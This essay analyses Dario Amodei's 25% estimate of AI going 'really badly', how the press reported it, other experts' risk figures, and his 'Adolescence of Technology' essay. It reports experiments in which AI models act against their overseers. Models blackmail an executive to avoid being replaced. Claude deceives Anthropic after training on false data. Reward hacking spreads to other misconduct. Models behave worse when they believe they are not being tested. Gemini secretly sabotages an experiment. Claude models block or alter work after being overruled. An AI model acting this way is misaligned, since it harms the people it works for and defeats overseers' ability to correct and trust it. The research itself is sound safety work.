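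or one in four. Now suppose that half of the disasters with autonomous models would kill everyone, along with a tenth of the national security disasters and none of the disasters involving jobs. The chance of extinction would be 4.5% from the first route and 0.9% from the second, or about 5% altogether. Someone with these beliefs could honestly tell an audience that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly, while thinking that extinction was five times less likely.

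The three routes aren't really independent. A government that rushes to beat a rival might also be careless about controlling its models, so one disaster would make another more likely. The total would be only 9% if the three always happened together, and 27% if no two could happen together. Readers therefore need to know how much Amodei thinks the dangers overlap to judge what his combined figure implies about any one of them, and he has not said.

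None of this shows that Amodei's own estimate of extinction is 5%. He might put nearly all of the 25% on runaway models and believe that most of those cases would be fatal. His answer implies only that, if he is consistent, he thinks extinction is at most 25% likely, because it is one of the ways things could go really badly.

### How the press reported it

Many reports dropped the distinction, including coverage by Axios, which hosted the summit. Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity", and presented the 25% as Amodei's answer. But its post of the video clip worded the question as how likely it was that AI "ends in disaster", which is much closer to what he answered. Three months before the summit, Axios had already presented his 10–25% estimate as the odds that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity.

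Technology websites made similar changes. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* called the event a "society-ending disaster", though it later said that he meant a range of things, including badly misused AI. It also compared his position to owning a car with a one-in-four chance of exploding each time it was started. The driver of such a car would have about a 6% chance of surviving ten trips. Amodei's 25% is the total chance of a very bad outcome, so the comparison makes the risk sound far worse than he claimed.

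Windows Central's headline understated the claim by attaching the 25% to the possibility that AI "could threaten job losses and security risks", which almost everybody would rate higher than 25%. The article's closing paragraphs exaggerated the claim by describing a 25% chance of "AI dooming us all".

A year later, stories about extinction routinely cited the number. In September 2026, Israel Hayom (2026) included it in a report on fears that AI could wipe out humanity. In the statement quoted there, Anthropic mentioned "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" but gave no probability. Reporters aren't entirely to blame for linking the number to extinction. VandeHei had asked for a p(doom), which many people understand to mean extinction, and Amodei gave a number right after complaining about the term. He could have avoided the confusion by naming the outcomes he was counting.

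### Hubinger, Hinton, Musk and the surveys

The story in Israel Hayom followed a public argument that began inside Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post had over 110 million views when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the panic that followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad within a few years. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Marks adds that more senior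 employees are generally more concerned.

Hubinger's estimate is lower than Amodei's, but it is for a worse outcome by a set date. The two estimates are compatible, but someone who accepted both would have to believe that extinction accounts for at least two-fifths of the bad outcomes, far more than in the worked example above. Amodei may not agree with Hubinger. Benjamin Mann, another of Anthropic's founders, gave a range of only 0–10% on a podcast in July 2025, so the company's leaders differ on the risk.

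| Source | Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Usually reported without one |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | AI destroys humanity | None |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 100 years |
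| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | About 0.4% (skilled forecasters) to 3% (AI experts) | Human extinction | By 2100 |

The comparison depends heavily on the period each estimate covers. If the researchers' median of 5% were spread evenly over a century, it would be about half a percent per decade, and Hubinger's figure would be about 20 times higher. If the risk is concentrated in the years when people first build systems more capable than themselves, as many of these researchers would probably say, the gap is much smaller. A table can't show which comparison is fair, because most of the people in it never said how they would spread the risk over time.

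Hinton told METR in 2024 that, by his own reasoning alone, the risk was above 50%. He lowered his estimate to 10–20% because other well-informed people disagreed. This is sensible, but it means that his published number partly reflects other people's opinions. Counting it as independent support for those opinions would count some of the same judgements twice.

Musk has been more relaxed about a similar figure. After his company released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good, and that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it happen. It is hard to tell from such remarks how much analysis he did to reach his number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists more extreme views. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. LeCun thinks any number is a wild guess, but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear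 holocaust.

The survey is a better guide to opinion in the field, because it covers 2,778 researchers and not just a few well-known ones. Its mean is nearly three times its median, so a minority with very high estimates pulls the average up. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. This may be because thinking about the risk makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried spend more time thinking about it.

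Small changes in wording also affect estimates. In the same survey, the median answer was 10% when the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people failing to control AI. It was 5% when the question covered every way AI might cause the same outcome, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the wider one. The two questions went to different groups of researchers, and the most likely reason for the result is that mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. If that can double researchers' answers, then a difference between 10% and 25%, from different people answering different questions, means very little.

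Perhaps the most careful answer came from Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. In a 2023 post he put about 20% on an AI takeover, about 20% on most people dying within ten years of powerful AI, and nearly 50% on humanity having irreversibly damaged its future in some way in that time. These outcomes overlap, so the figures shouldn't be added together. Newspapers reported a 50% chance of doom, but his largest number covered much more than death or takeover. That is also the best reason not to treat Amodei's 25% as an estimate of either.

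### Objections to the number

Amodei has never published a calculation behind the 25%. Yoshua Bengio explained his 2023 estimate of 20%. He saw a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a better than even chance that the AI or its users would then turn it against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, so the 20% was also rough. But because Bengio gave his steps, a reader who thinks human-level AI is less likely can adjust his estimate, which isn't possible with Amodei's.

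A defender can answer that no good model exists, because nobody has a record of earlier civilisations that built powerful AI, so an honest expert must either give a rough judgement or refuse to answer. Axios reports that inside the laboratories a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Read that way, the 25% is informative enough, since it rules out both "one in a thousand" and "more likely than not", though Amodei's usual range of 10–25% conveys the vagueness better. It would still be a mistake to use the 25% in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a measured failure rate.

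The missing date is harder to excuse. A 25% chance of disaster by 2030 would justify emergency measures today, while the same chance spread over two centuries would leave time to learn. Amodei's other statements suggest that he means something closer to the first. He expected powerful AI within a few years and described the period around its arrival as a passage that humanity either gets through or doesn't, which implies a horizon of perhaps a decade or two. He could easily have stated that horizon, and without it nobody can tell how fast he expects the risk to fall after that period.

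The forecast also can't be properly scored. People can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained on the days she said 25%, but AI will go well or badly only once. A good outcome would hardly distinguish Amodei's estimate from a 5% estimate of disaster, since it would be 75% likely on his and 95% likely on the other, a ratio of less than 1.3 to 1. If AI goes badly enough, there may be nobody left to score the forecast. A good outcome would also be ambiguous because warnings that led people to prevent a catastrophe would then look wrong. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said that the higher it gets, the more likely people are to rally and prevent a catastrophe, as Axios reported in June 2025.

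A forecaster's record on predictions that come due sooner, such as those about jobs or the arrival of powerful AI, may not show how far to trust their long-term forecasts. Researchers who followed up on the forecasting tournament found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their long-term forecasts. But the exact figure matters less than it seems. Almost nobody would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe from an aircraft, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and very few would accept 3%, so someone who hears 10% and someone who hears 25% have much the same reason to demand precautions. The number does matter for more drastic choices, such as whether to forgo AI's benefits for a generation, and a forecast that no one can check is a poor basis for those.

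Critics have long said that Amodei's warnings are good for business, and the charge applies to his 25% estimate too, since a technology that might end civilisation must be powerful. QOSHE's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026), a copy of a *New Republic* column, complains that companies such as Anthropic regularly warn of danger and then take in tens of billions of dollars. Some people saw Hubinger's post as calculated too, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

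It is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive, but that would better explain why a company might publicise an estimate than why the estimate is so high. Amodei's estimate was already 10–20% in July 2023, when Anthropic was a small company that had just raised $450 million, and it has barely changed while the business has grown enormously. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely and has no model to sell, gives a similar range.

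### "Cosmic dice"

Amodei came closest to explaining why he dislikes p(doom) in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He recalled asking himself, around 2016, whether to work in AI at all. Some people then imagined building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice, with some fixed, random probability of disaster", and he wrote that people still do. He thought this view was fundamentally wrong because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do.

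He gave examples for the main dangers. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on what safeguards the developer builds and how well it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can inspect its internal workings, and whether the developer is willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He conceded that nobody could reduce the risks to zero, but wrote that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

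This may look like a retreat from the 25%, but the two fit together if the 25% is a forecast of what people will actually do. An overall probability is an average over the possible choices:

P(disaster) = P(care) × P(disaster | care) + P(carelessness) × P(disaster | carelessness)

Here the vertical bar means "given". Suppose the chance of disaster is 5% if companies and governments are careful and 45% if they are not, and that the two cases are equally likely. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 45%, or 25%. With these invented numbers, Amodei could say both that the chance of disaster is one in four and that the right choices would make it small. "Our odds are good" is also consistent with them, since a 75% chance of success is odds of three to one in favour.

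If good choices can make the risk very small, then most of Amodei's 25% must come from his expectation that companies and governments may not make them. A critic of the industry could reasonably find that more damning than a risk that came down to chance, because developers, including Anthropic, would be responsible for much of the danger.

The argument that choices can make the risk very small also assumes that some available choice leads to safe AI. Two months earlier, Hubinger had said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence. If no method works in time, developers can still refuse to build the most dangerous systems, but building them carefully won't bring the risk down to 5%. Amodei wrote that he believed safe AI was possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He didn't say how small "very small" was, and he gave no new figure to replace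 the 25%.

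## January 2026: "The Adolescence of Technology" on uncontrolled AI and mass-casualty attacks

On 26 January 2026, four months after giving his 25% estimate, Amodei posted "The Adolescence of Technology" on his website. The essay, a companion to "Machines of Loving Grace", discusses the dangers behind that estimate in about 20,000 words. The title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself.

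### A country of 50 million geniuses

Amodei asked readers to suppose that in about 2027 a country of 50 million people appeared somewhere in the world, all of them far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. They might be completely obedient or have motives that seemed alien to everyone else, and they would work much faster than other people. He then asked what a national security adviser ought to worry about, and gave five answers:

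1. The country might have hostile aims and overpower everyone else.
2. It might follow orders, including orders from people who want to kill on a huge scale.
3. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
4. It might be peaceful but so productive that it put vast numbers of people out of work and concentrated wealth in a few hands.
5. It might change the world so quickly that it caused harm nobody had foreseen.

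The adviser's point of view suits the problem because security officials routinely prepare for what a rival could do without waiting for proof of what it intends. But a developer trains and tests its models, which nobody does with the citizens of a foreign country before they arrive, and that difference ought to be reassuring. Much of what Amodei wrote about the first danger concerns how far people can rely on this training and testing.

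Amodei thought there was little time to find out. Axios quoted his view that if progress continued at its current rate, AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He also wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without human help.

Amodei set three rules for discussing these risks, which Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, recommended to legislators. The first was to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant believing that doom is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people had dominated the debate, demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. The second was to acknowledge uncertainty, since his own concerns might prove moot. The third was that governments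 should "intervene as surgically as possible", with the lightest rules that would work.

In explaining the rule about uncertainty, Amodei wrote that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". This is a little surprising, because he had given a likelihood in September.

### Why AI might turn on people

Amodei began by rejecting two views. The first was that AI can't rebel because developers train it to do what people ask, so it is no more dangerous than a robot vacuum cleaner. He answered that models already do many things nobody asked for, including flattering and deceiving users and cheating on tasks, and that developers find this behaviour hard to predict or control.

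On the second view, powerful AI is bound to seek power. The argument that Amodei had in mind goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train a model to succeed at a huge variety of tasks.
2. More money, computing power or influence would help with most of them. (Theorists call this instrumental convergence, because different goals call for the same means.)
3. The model therefore learns to gain power whatever its task is.
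4. Once it is intelligent and independent enough, it applies that lesson to the whole world, and people lose control of it or die.

He wrote that this mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof. After more than a decade working with AI systems, he had become sceptical of attempts to predict their behaviour from first principles. He particularly doubted the assumption that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Anthropic's researchers had found models to be much stranger than that. A model learns a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from human writing, and later training seems mostly to select among these personas instead of giving it a new goal.

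Amodei described several ways a model with a humanlike character might still be dangerous. It might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it was trained on. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide, for example, that people deserve extinction because they eat animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat everyone else. Or it might develop a paranoid or violent personality, as some people do.

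His conclusion doesn't require any of these stories to be likely. City AM's *Anthropic chief* quotes him as calling the combination of "intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability" both plausible and "a recipe for existential danger". Each of the four matters, because a brilliant system that only answers questions can't seize anything by itself, and one that forgets its aims every few minutes can't carry out a long plan. If developers could reliably correct a system's aims, they could fix the problem when they saw it. Companies are deliberately building the first three properties into their products, so safety depends mostly on whether developers can control them.

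This argument is stronger than the one he rejected, because refuting any one of the stories doesn't refute the others. It is also less informative, because "plausible" could mean a 1% chance or a 40% chance, and a list of things that might go wrong doesn't establish which is closer.

### What Claude did in the experiments

Amodei supported the argument with three laboratory experiments on Claude. In the first, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived Anthropic's employees and undermined their instructions, apparently because it believed that it should resist evil people. This is worrying because a false belief about its makers was enough to turn Claude against them, even though its values may have been decent.

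The second was the blackmail test he had described to newspaper readers in 2025. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* gives the full design. The model plays "Alex", an AI system that reads and sends email at a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. From the emails it learns that the company is dropping that aim, that an executive named Kyle Johnson will replace it with another system at five o'clock, and that Johnson is having an affair. The researchers removed honest alternatives by writing emails which implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that his superiors could not be reached.

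The researchers ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Changing the scenario showed what was driving the behaviour of Claude Opus 4:

| Version of the scenario | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Replacement and a conflict of goals | 96% |
| The same, with an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
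| Replacement by a better system with the same goals | 86% |
| No replacement and no conflict | 0% |

Even when directly told not to, the model still blackmailed Johnson more than a third of the time. But the 96% is not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail a real employer, because the researchers had repeatedly rewritten the scenarios to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They knew of no such case in actual use. The test did show that the safety training of the time had not removed the behaviour.

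The third experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task to collect the reward without doing the work. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and then began to misbehave in other, more destructive ways. Amodei attributed this to Claude having decided it must be a "bad person". Anthropic fixed the problem by telling Claude that it should cheat, because cheating would help Anthropic find the flaws. Cheating then no longer conflicted with being good, and the wider misbehaviour stopped.

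*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports the finding but complicates the explanation. Misalignment rose clearly when models began to cheat, while models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. Models whose instructions presented cheating as acceptable behaved about as well as those that had never cheated. The researchers then tried to instil the same belief by training a model on artificial documents. The model stated the belief and defended it under hostile questioning, but did not get the same protection from misalignment. If cheating corrupts a model by changing its opinion of itself, that opinion may not be the one the model states.

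### Artificial tests, rival systems and checks before release

Critics say the researchers in such experiments entrap the model by building a situation in which bad behaviour is the logical response, then act surprised when it occurs. Amodei replied that ordinary training might contain similar traps by accident, which developers would recognise only afterwards. The cheating experiment is a good example, since nobody intended to teach Claude to see itself as bad. His reply is a good reason to run artificial tests, but it doesn't help estimate how many such traps real training contains.

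Another objection is that many AI systems could keep one another in check, as people and countries do. Amodei doubted this because AI companies use similar training methods, which might fail in the same way at every company at once. Researchers had tuned the blackmail scenario against Claude, but it also worked on most of the other companies' models, which gives his view some support.

Amodei also argued that companies may not discover a dangerous model before releasing it, because models can now often tell when they are in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so during some of its safety evaluations, and when researchers altered a model's internal state to make it believe that it was not in a test, it behaved worse. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in the blackmail scenario after asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed Johnson 55.1% of the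 time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in an evaluation. The comparison is only suggestive, since a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but a gap that large is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model by watching how it behaves.

### Four defences

Amodei's first defence was to give the model a good character. Anthropic trains Claude with a written constitution, a statement of values for the model to keep in mind during training tasks. The newest version, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), came out a few days before the essay. Older approaches relied on long lists of rules, such as not helping someone hotwire a car. The new document mostly explains principles and the reasons for them, and encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical, balanced and thoughtful person. Anthropic had found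 that training at the level of character carried over well to new situations. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who published notes on the essay, commented that models trained to think of themselves as people will of course imitate people.

Amodei's second defence was interpretability, which he had argued for in April 2025. He reported that researchers could now trace the circuits behind more complex behaviour, such as rhyming and reasoning about what other people believe. The third defence was to monitor models in use and publish what goes wrong. Anthropic issues a "system card" with each model, often hundreds of pages long, and had itself publicised the blackmail result.

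These three defences depend on a company choosing to use them, and Amodei expected competition to make that choice harder. His fourth defence was legislation, which he believed was "the only solution" to this problem. He favoured mild laws, however, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to disclose their safety practices and exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He thought stricter rules should wait for stronger evidence of particular dangers, because rules written too early might produce "safety theater" that wastes time and protects nobody.

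Amodei explained that a credible risk was enough for Anthropic to accept large costs itself, but that regulation imposes costs on others. This reasoning is fair to rival companies but much less fair to the public. If a model escapes control, most of the people it harms will never have agreed to the risk, and their claim to protection is at least as strong as that of a company that would have to pay for safety tests.

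Anthropic also sells these defences. Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* noted how often Amodei cites the constitution, which distinguishes Claude from its competitors. Kahn described the essay as partly a "novella-length marketing message", though he did not think it was insincere. Businesses want reliable and controllable models, so the same work often serves both safety and marketing.

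### Claude's conduct since the essay

Amodei set a goal for 2026 of training Claude so that it "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution". He gave no threshold for "almost never", and people can disagree about the spirit of a document, so there is no simple way to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal.

Anthropic has done very well on the failures it already knew about. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the blackmail to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training was ordinary conversation, with almost no examples of the model acting on its own with tools like email. They think Claude treated the unfamiliar scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI systems in such stories usually do.

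The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which it resists similar temptations, but this cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient remedy was to train Claude to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own, a task very different from the test. This worked as well as the best of the other datasets with one twenty-eighth as much text. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

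Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 0% on these tests, so Claude had already passed them when Amodei announced his goal. Kutasov and colleagues also wrote that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating, and that Anthropic's audits could not yet rule out catastrophic actions by Claude in some untested situation.

Models do worse in tests designed to find new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model works as a research assistant at an AI company. The model has objected to an experiment on another model's ability to report on itself, and its managers have overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. None of the five Claude models did so in a combined 100 runs, but in 39 of those runs they blocked or altered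 the experiment without permission and told the team. The rate ranged from 2 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Opus 4.6.

Openness is an improvement because managers who know what a model has done can reverse it, but the model has still overridden them. In July, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported a case that shows this difficulty. In a simulation, Claude found that a new Anthropic model appeared to have failed a safety test. A fictional Amodei reviewed the evidence and told Claude to drop the matter. Claude instead helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing.

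Many people would admire an employee who did that. But Claude showed much the same disposition in the experiment where it came to believe that Anthropic was evil, and there its reason to disobey was based on false information. A developer that wants its model to act on conscience must be confident that the model will judge the facts correctly, even when somebody is trying to fool it. Anthropic has made Claude much less deceptive in the situations it knows how to test, but models overrode their managers in 39% of runs, which is more than "almost never" even for a scenario that researchers built to provoke them.

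### Ability, motive and mass-casualty attacks

Amodei's second danger is that even an obedient model could help someone kill millions of people. He argued that people have been fairly safe from such attacks because the ability to carry one out and the wish to do so rarely occur in the same person. A virologist with a doctorate usually has a career, a stable life and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill people usually lacks the discipline or skill. An AI system that could guide the loner through the work would give him the virologist's ability without changing his motives.

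The argument can be written as

expected attacks = N × P(motive) × P(ability | motive)

where N is the number of people and the last term is the chance that someone who wants to carry out such an attack is able to. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people in the world have the motive and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance of an attack is then about 1% a year, or just under 10% over a decade. If AI tripled each person's chance, the risk over a decade would rise to about 26%. If AI raised it a hundredfold, the world could expect an attack every year.

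Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He seems to have had trials like Anthropic's own in mind. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on relevant tasks by a factor of 2.53 in a trial Anthropic published in May 2025. Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons, and it added stronger safeguards as a precaution.

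Someone who does 2.53 times as well on a test is not necessarily 2.53 times as likely to kill people. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that company tests arguably miss the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt the threat, and that outsiders often can't tell what the tests measure. The tripling is best read as a sign that models have become useful for some of the necessary steps. Expert opinion has also shifted towards seeing more risk. In December 2024 a review by researchers at several universities and companies found no immediate risk from the models of the time. By April 2025 OpenAI, whose earlier tests the review had cited, thought its models were close to a high level of risk.

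Amodei answered several objections, including the claim sceptics made in 2023 that anyone could already find the relevant information online. He replied that a determined amateur lacks practical guidance more than facts, and that a model can provide it over weeks or months, much as technical support staff help someone with a faulty computer. He took most seriously the objection that people who want to commit mass murder may not use the means available. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, who runs a research organisation concerned with such risks, as saying that the first question to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". Most people are "busy", he said, and so don't want to do it.

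Amodei largely agreed, and wrote that he would bet against an attack happening immediately after one became widely possible. But he thought that over a few years and across millions of people there was a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". He called the rarity of the motive flimsy protection. This seems right, but nobody can measure how many people would attempt such an attack if it became easier, since the difficulty has always put most of them off. It is therefore impossible to say whether the true risk is closer to 1% a decade or 30%.

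Amodei focused on biology because a disease can spread by itself, while defenders have to detect it and treat people one by one. He also considered AI-led cyberattacks a serious threat, but thought defenders had a better chance of keeping up with them.

### Safeguards against attackers

Helping with biological weapons is one of the few things that Claude's constitution forbids absolutely. Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. These classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. No law requires a company to keep them, and Amodei feared that competitors would save money by removing theirs.

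He therefore wanted transparency rules here too, possibly followed by laws aimed at biological risks. He also wanted governments to require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. In one MIT study, nearly all suppliers filled an order that screening should have caught. Better disease monitoring, air purification and faster vaccines would reduce the harm from any attack that wasn't prevented, and from natural epidemics.

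This is the most practical part of the essay. Screening and vaccines work whichever model an attacker uses, including a downloaded one with its safeguards removed, whereas classifiers protect only against misuse of the models they monitor.

### The dispute over "doomerism"

The angriest replies came from people who worry about AI more than Amodei does. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with his core message that AI poses massive risks that humanity may well mishandle. But Greenblatt thought it reasonable to believe that an AI takeover was very likely, and objected to Amodei's apparent dismissal of this view as doomerism. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went further in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, calling some of Amodei's descriptions of other views "on the level of a clear strawman". He read Amodei as telling people to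 take the possibility of everyone dying seriously, but not so seriously that they spoke plainly about it or asked for major sacrifices.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, also objected to what he and his host called the "inevitability" strawman in Shapira's podcast episode *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. The critics have the stronger argument here. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states what they expect to happen if someone builds superintelligence, and they wrote the book to persuade people not to build it. People who think a disaster is very likely on the present course, but avoidable, don't believe it is inevitable.

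On the substance, Yudkowsky replied that an AI does not need a single goal to seek power. He argued that theorists use the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips because it is simple. If a superintelligence had a hundred goals and 99 of them needed only limited resources, it would use everything else within its reach for the hundredth. The outcome for people would be much the same unless their welfare was among its goals. In his view, what Amodei called a hidden assumption is a conclusion that follows from strong optimisation of almost any kind.

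Whether that settles the matter depends on whether future systems will optimise in this way. A model trained to write software might predict that seizing a datacentre would help it finish, yet still just write the software, because training has given it a programmer's habits and no general tendency to maximise anything. Most people pass up chances to gain power for similar reasons. Current models look much more like this than like paperclip machines, which supports Amodei's view. His critics answer that systems that plan ruthlessly towards a goal will be more effective, so somebody will eventually build one, and that the mild habits of today's models are poor evidence about systems far more capable than people. Neither side can test its claim about superintelligence yet, and Amodei's evidence comes entirely from weaker models.

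Greenblatt also thought the essay gave the impression that Anthropic had the problem under control, and that it would not be taking unreasonable risks if it had a small lead that it could use for safety work. He doubted that many of Anthropic's safety staff believed this. Evan Hubinger's statement in September that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence suggests that Greenblatt was right about at least one of the most senior staff. Amodei had presented his four defences only as ways to reduce the risk, but a reader could easily finish that part of the essay without learning that the central problem was unsolved.

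Other readers suspected him of exaggerating. Quartz described the warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Kahn recalled that in early 2025 Amodei had predicted that AI would write up to 90% of code within six to nine months. This largely came true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was 20–40%. He may be better at predicting what AI can do than how fast other people will use it. That should cast more doubt on his forecasts about jobs than on his warnings about a loss of control, since a model could escape from the company that built it without being widely used.

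Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and innovation at the University of Texas School of Law, welcomed the rule against doomerism and took it as support for light regulation. He wanted legislators to intervene only against proven risks at the frontier. He said lawmakers had repeated exaggerated claims to him, such as the immediate disappearance of entire jobs, though the best-known forecast of rapid job losses from AI is Amodei's own.

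## January to March 2026: Dictatorship, concentrated wealth and the dispute with the Pentagon

Amodei's third danger was that those who already had power, such as governments or large companies, would use obedient AI to gain far more and keep it permanently. Dictators today need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse the worst ones. An AI system trained to obey would not refuse, so he thought a dictatorship that relied on AI could be more repressive than any before it and much harder to overthrow.

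### Four tools and four possible abusers

Amodei described four tools that such a ruler might use. Fully autonomous weapons, perhaps millions or billions of armed drones, could defeat any army abroad and follow every citizen at home. AI surveillance could break into the world's computers, read everyone's messages and identify people who disagreed with the government, including some who had never said so openly. AI models that people talked to every day could spread propaganda, which might shift their loyalties over months or years. A country of geniuses in a datacenter could act as a "virtual Bismarck", giving strategic advice to whoever controlled it.

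He then ranked the possible abusers by their access to AI, the power they already had and their record of repression. The Chinese Communist Party came first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and its autocratic government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He added that the Chinese people would probably suffer most. Democracies with advanced AI came second. They have safeguards against turning their armies and spies on their own citizens, but a handful of people could operate AI tools and get around them. Other autocracies with large datacentres on their soil came third, because they could seize those datacentres. He had opposed big datacentres in the Gulf for the same reason in 2025. AI companies came last because, although they have the best models and daily contact with millions of people, they lack the authority and armed force of a state.

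Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, found it "curious" that AI companies ranked below other autocracies as threats. The order suits the head of an AI company, but it is unflattering to Anthropic's own customers in Washington, because it places democratic governments above every dictatorship except China's.

### Nuclear deterrence and countermeasures

Amodei was not sure that the threat of nuclear retaliation would still protect a country from an enemy with better AI. Powerful AI might find a way to locate the submarines that now guarantee retaliation, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect a launch. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda so gradually that there was never a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. He thought the stakes were too high to rely on these methods failing, though he did not claim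 that any would work.

He gave a similar answer to people who expected defences to keep pace. Drones can fight drones and better security can stop better hacking, but he thought the defender would need AI about as powerful as the attacker's. Defence would then depend on a balance of power in AI, which might not last if an early lead proved durable. Even a stable balance would protect countries only from one another, and each government could still use its AI against its own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

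### Arming democracies, within limits

Amodei's first remedy was not to sell China chips, chipmaking tools or datacentres. He had made the case at Davos on 20 January, as the Trump administration moved to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." In the essay, six days later, he mocked the argument that such sales help America win by spreading its technology, comparing them to arming North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

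The comparison is a good reply to anyone who measures victory by market share. But selling chips resembles arming North Korea only if the chips will soon produce something with the military value of nuclear weapons, as Amodei believes and others dispute. A nuclear missile is useful only as a weapon or a threat, whereas the same chips can run a hospital's software or a surveillance system.

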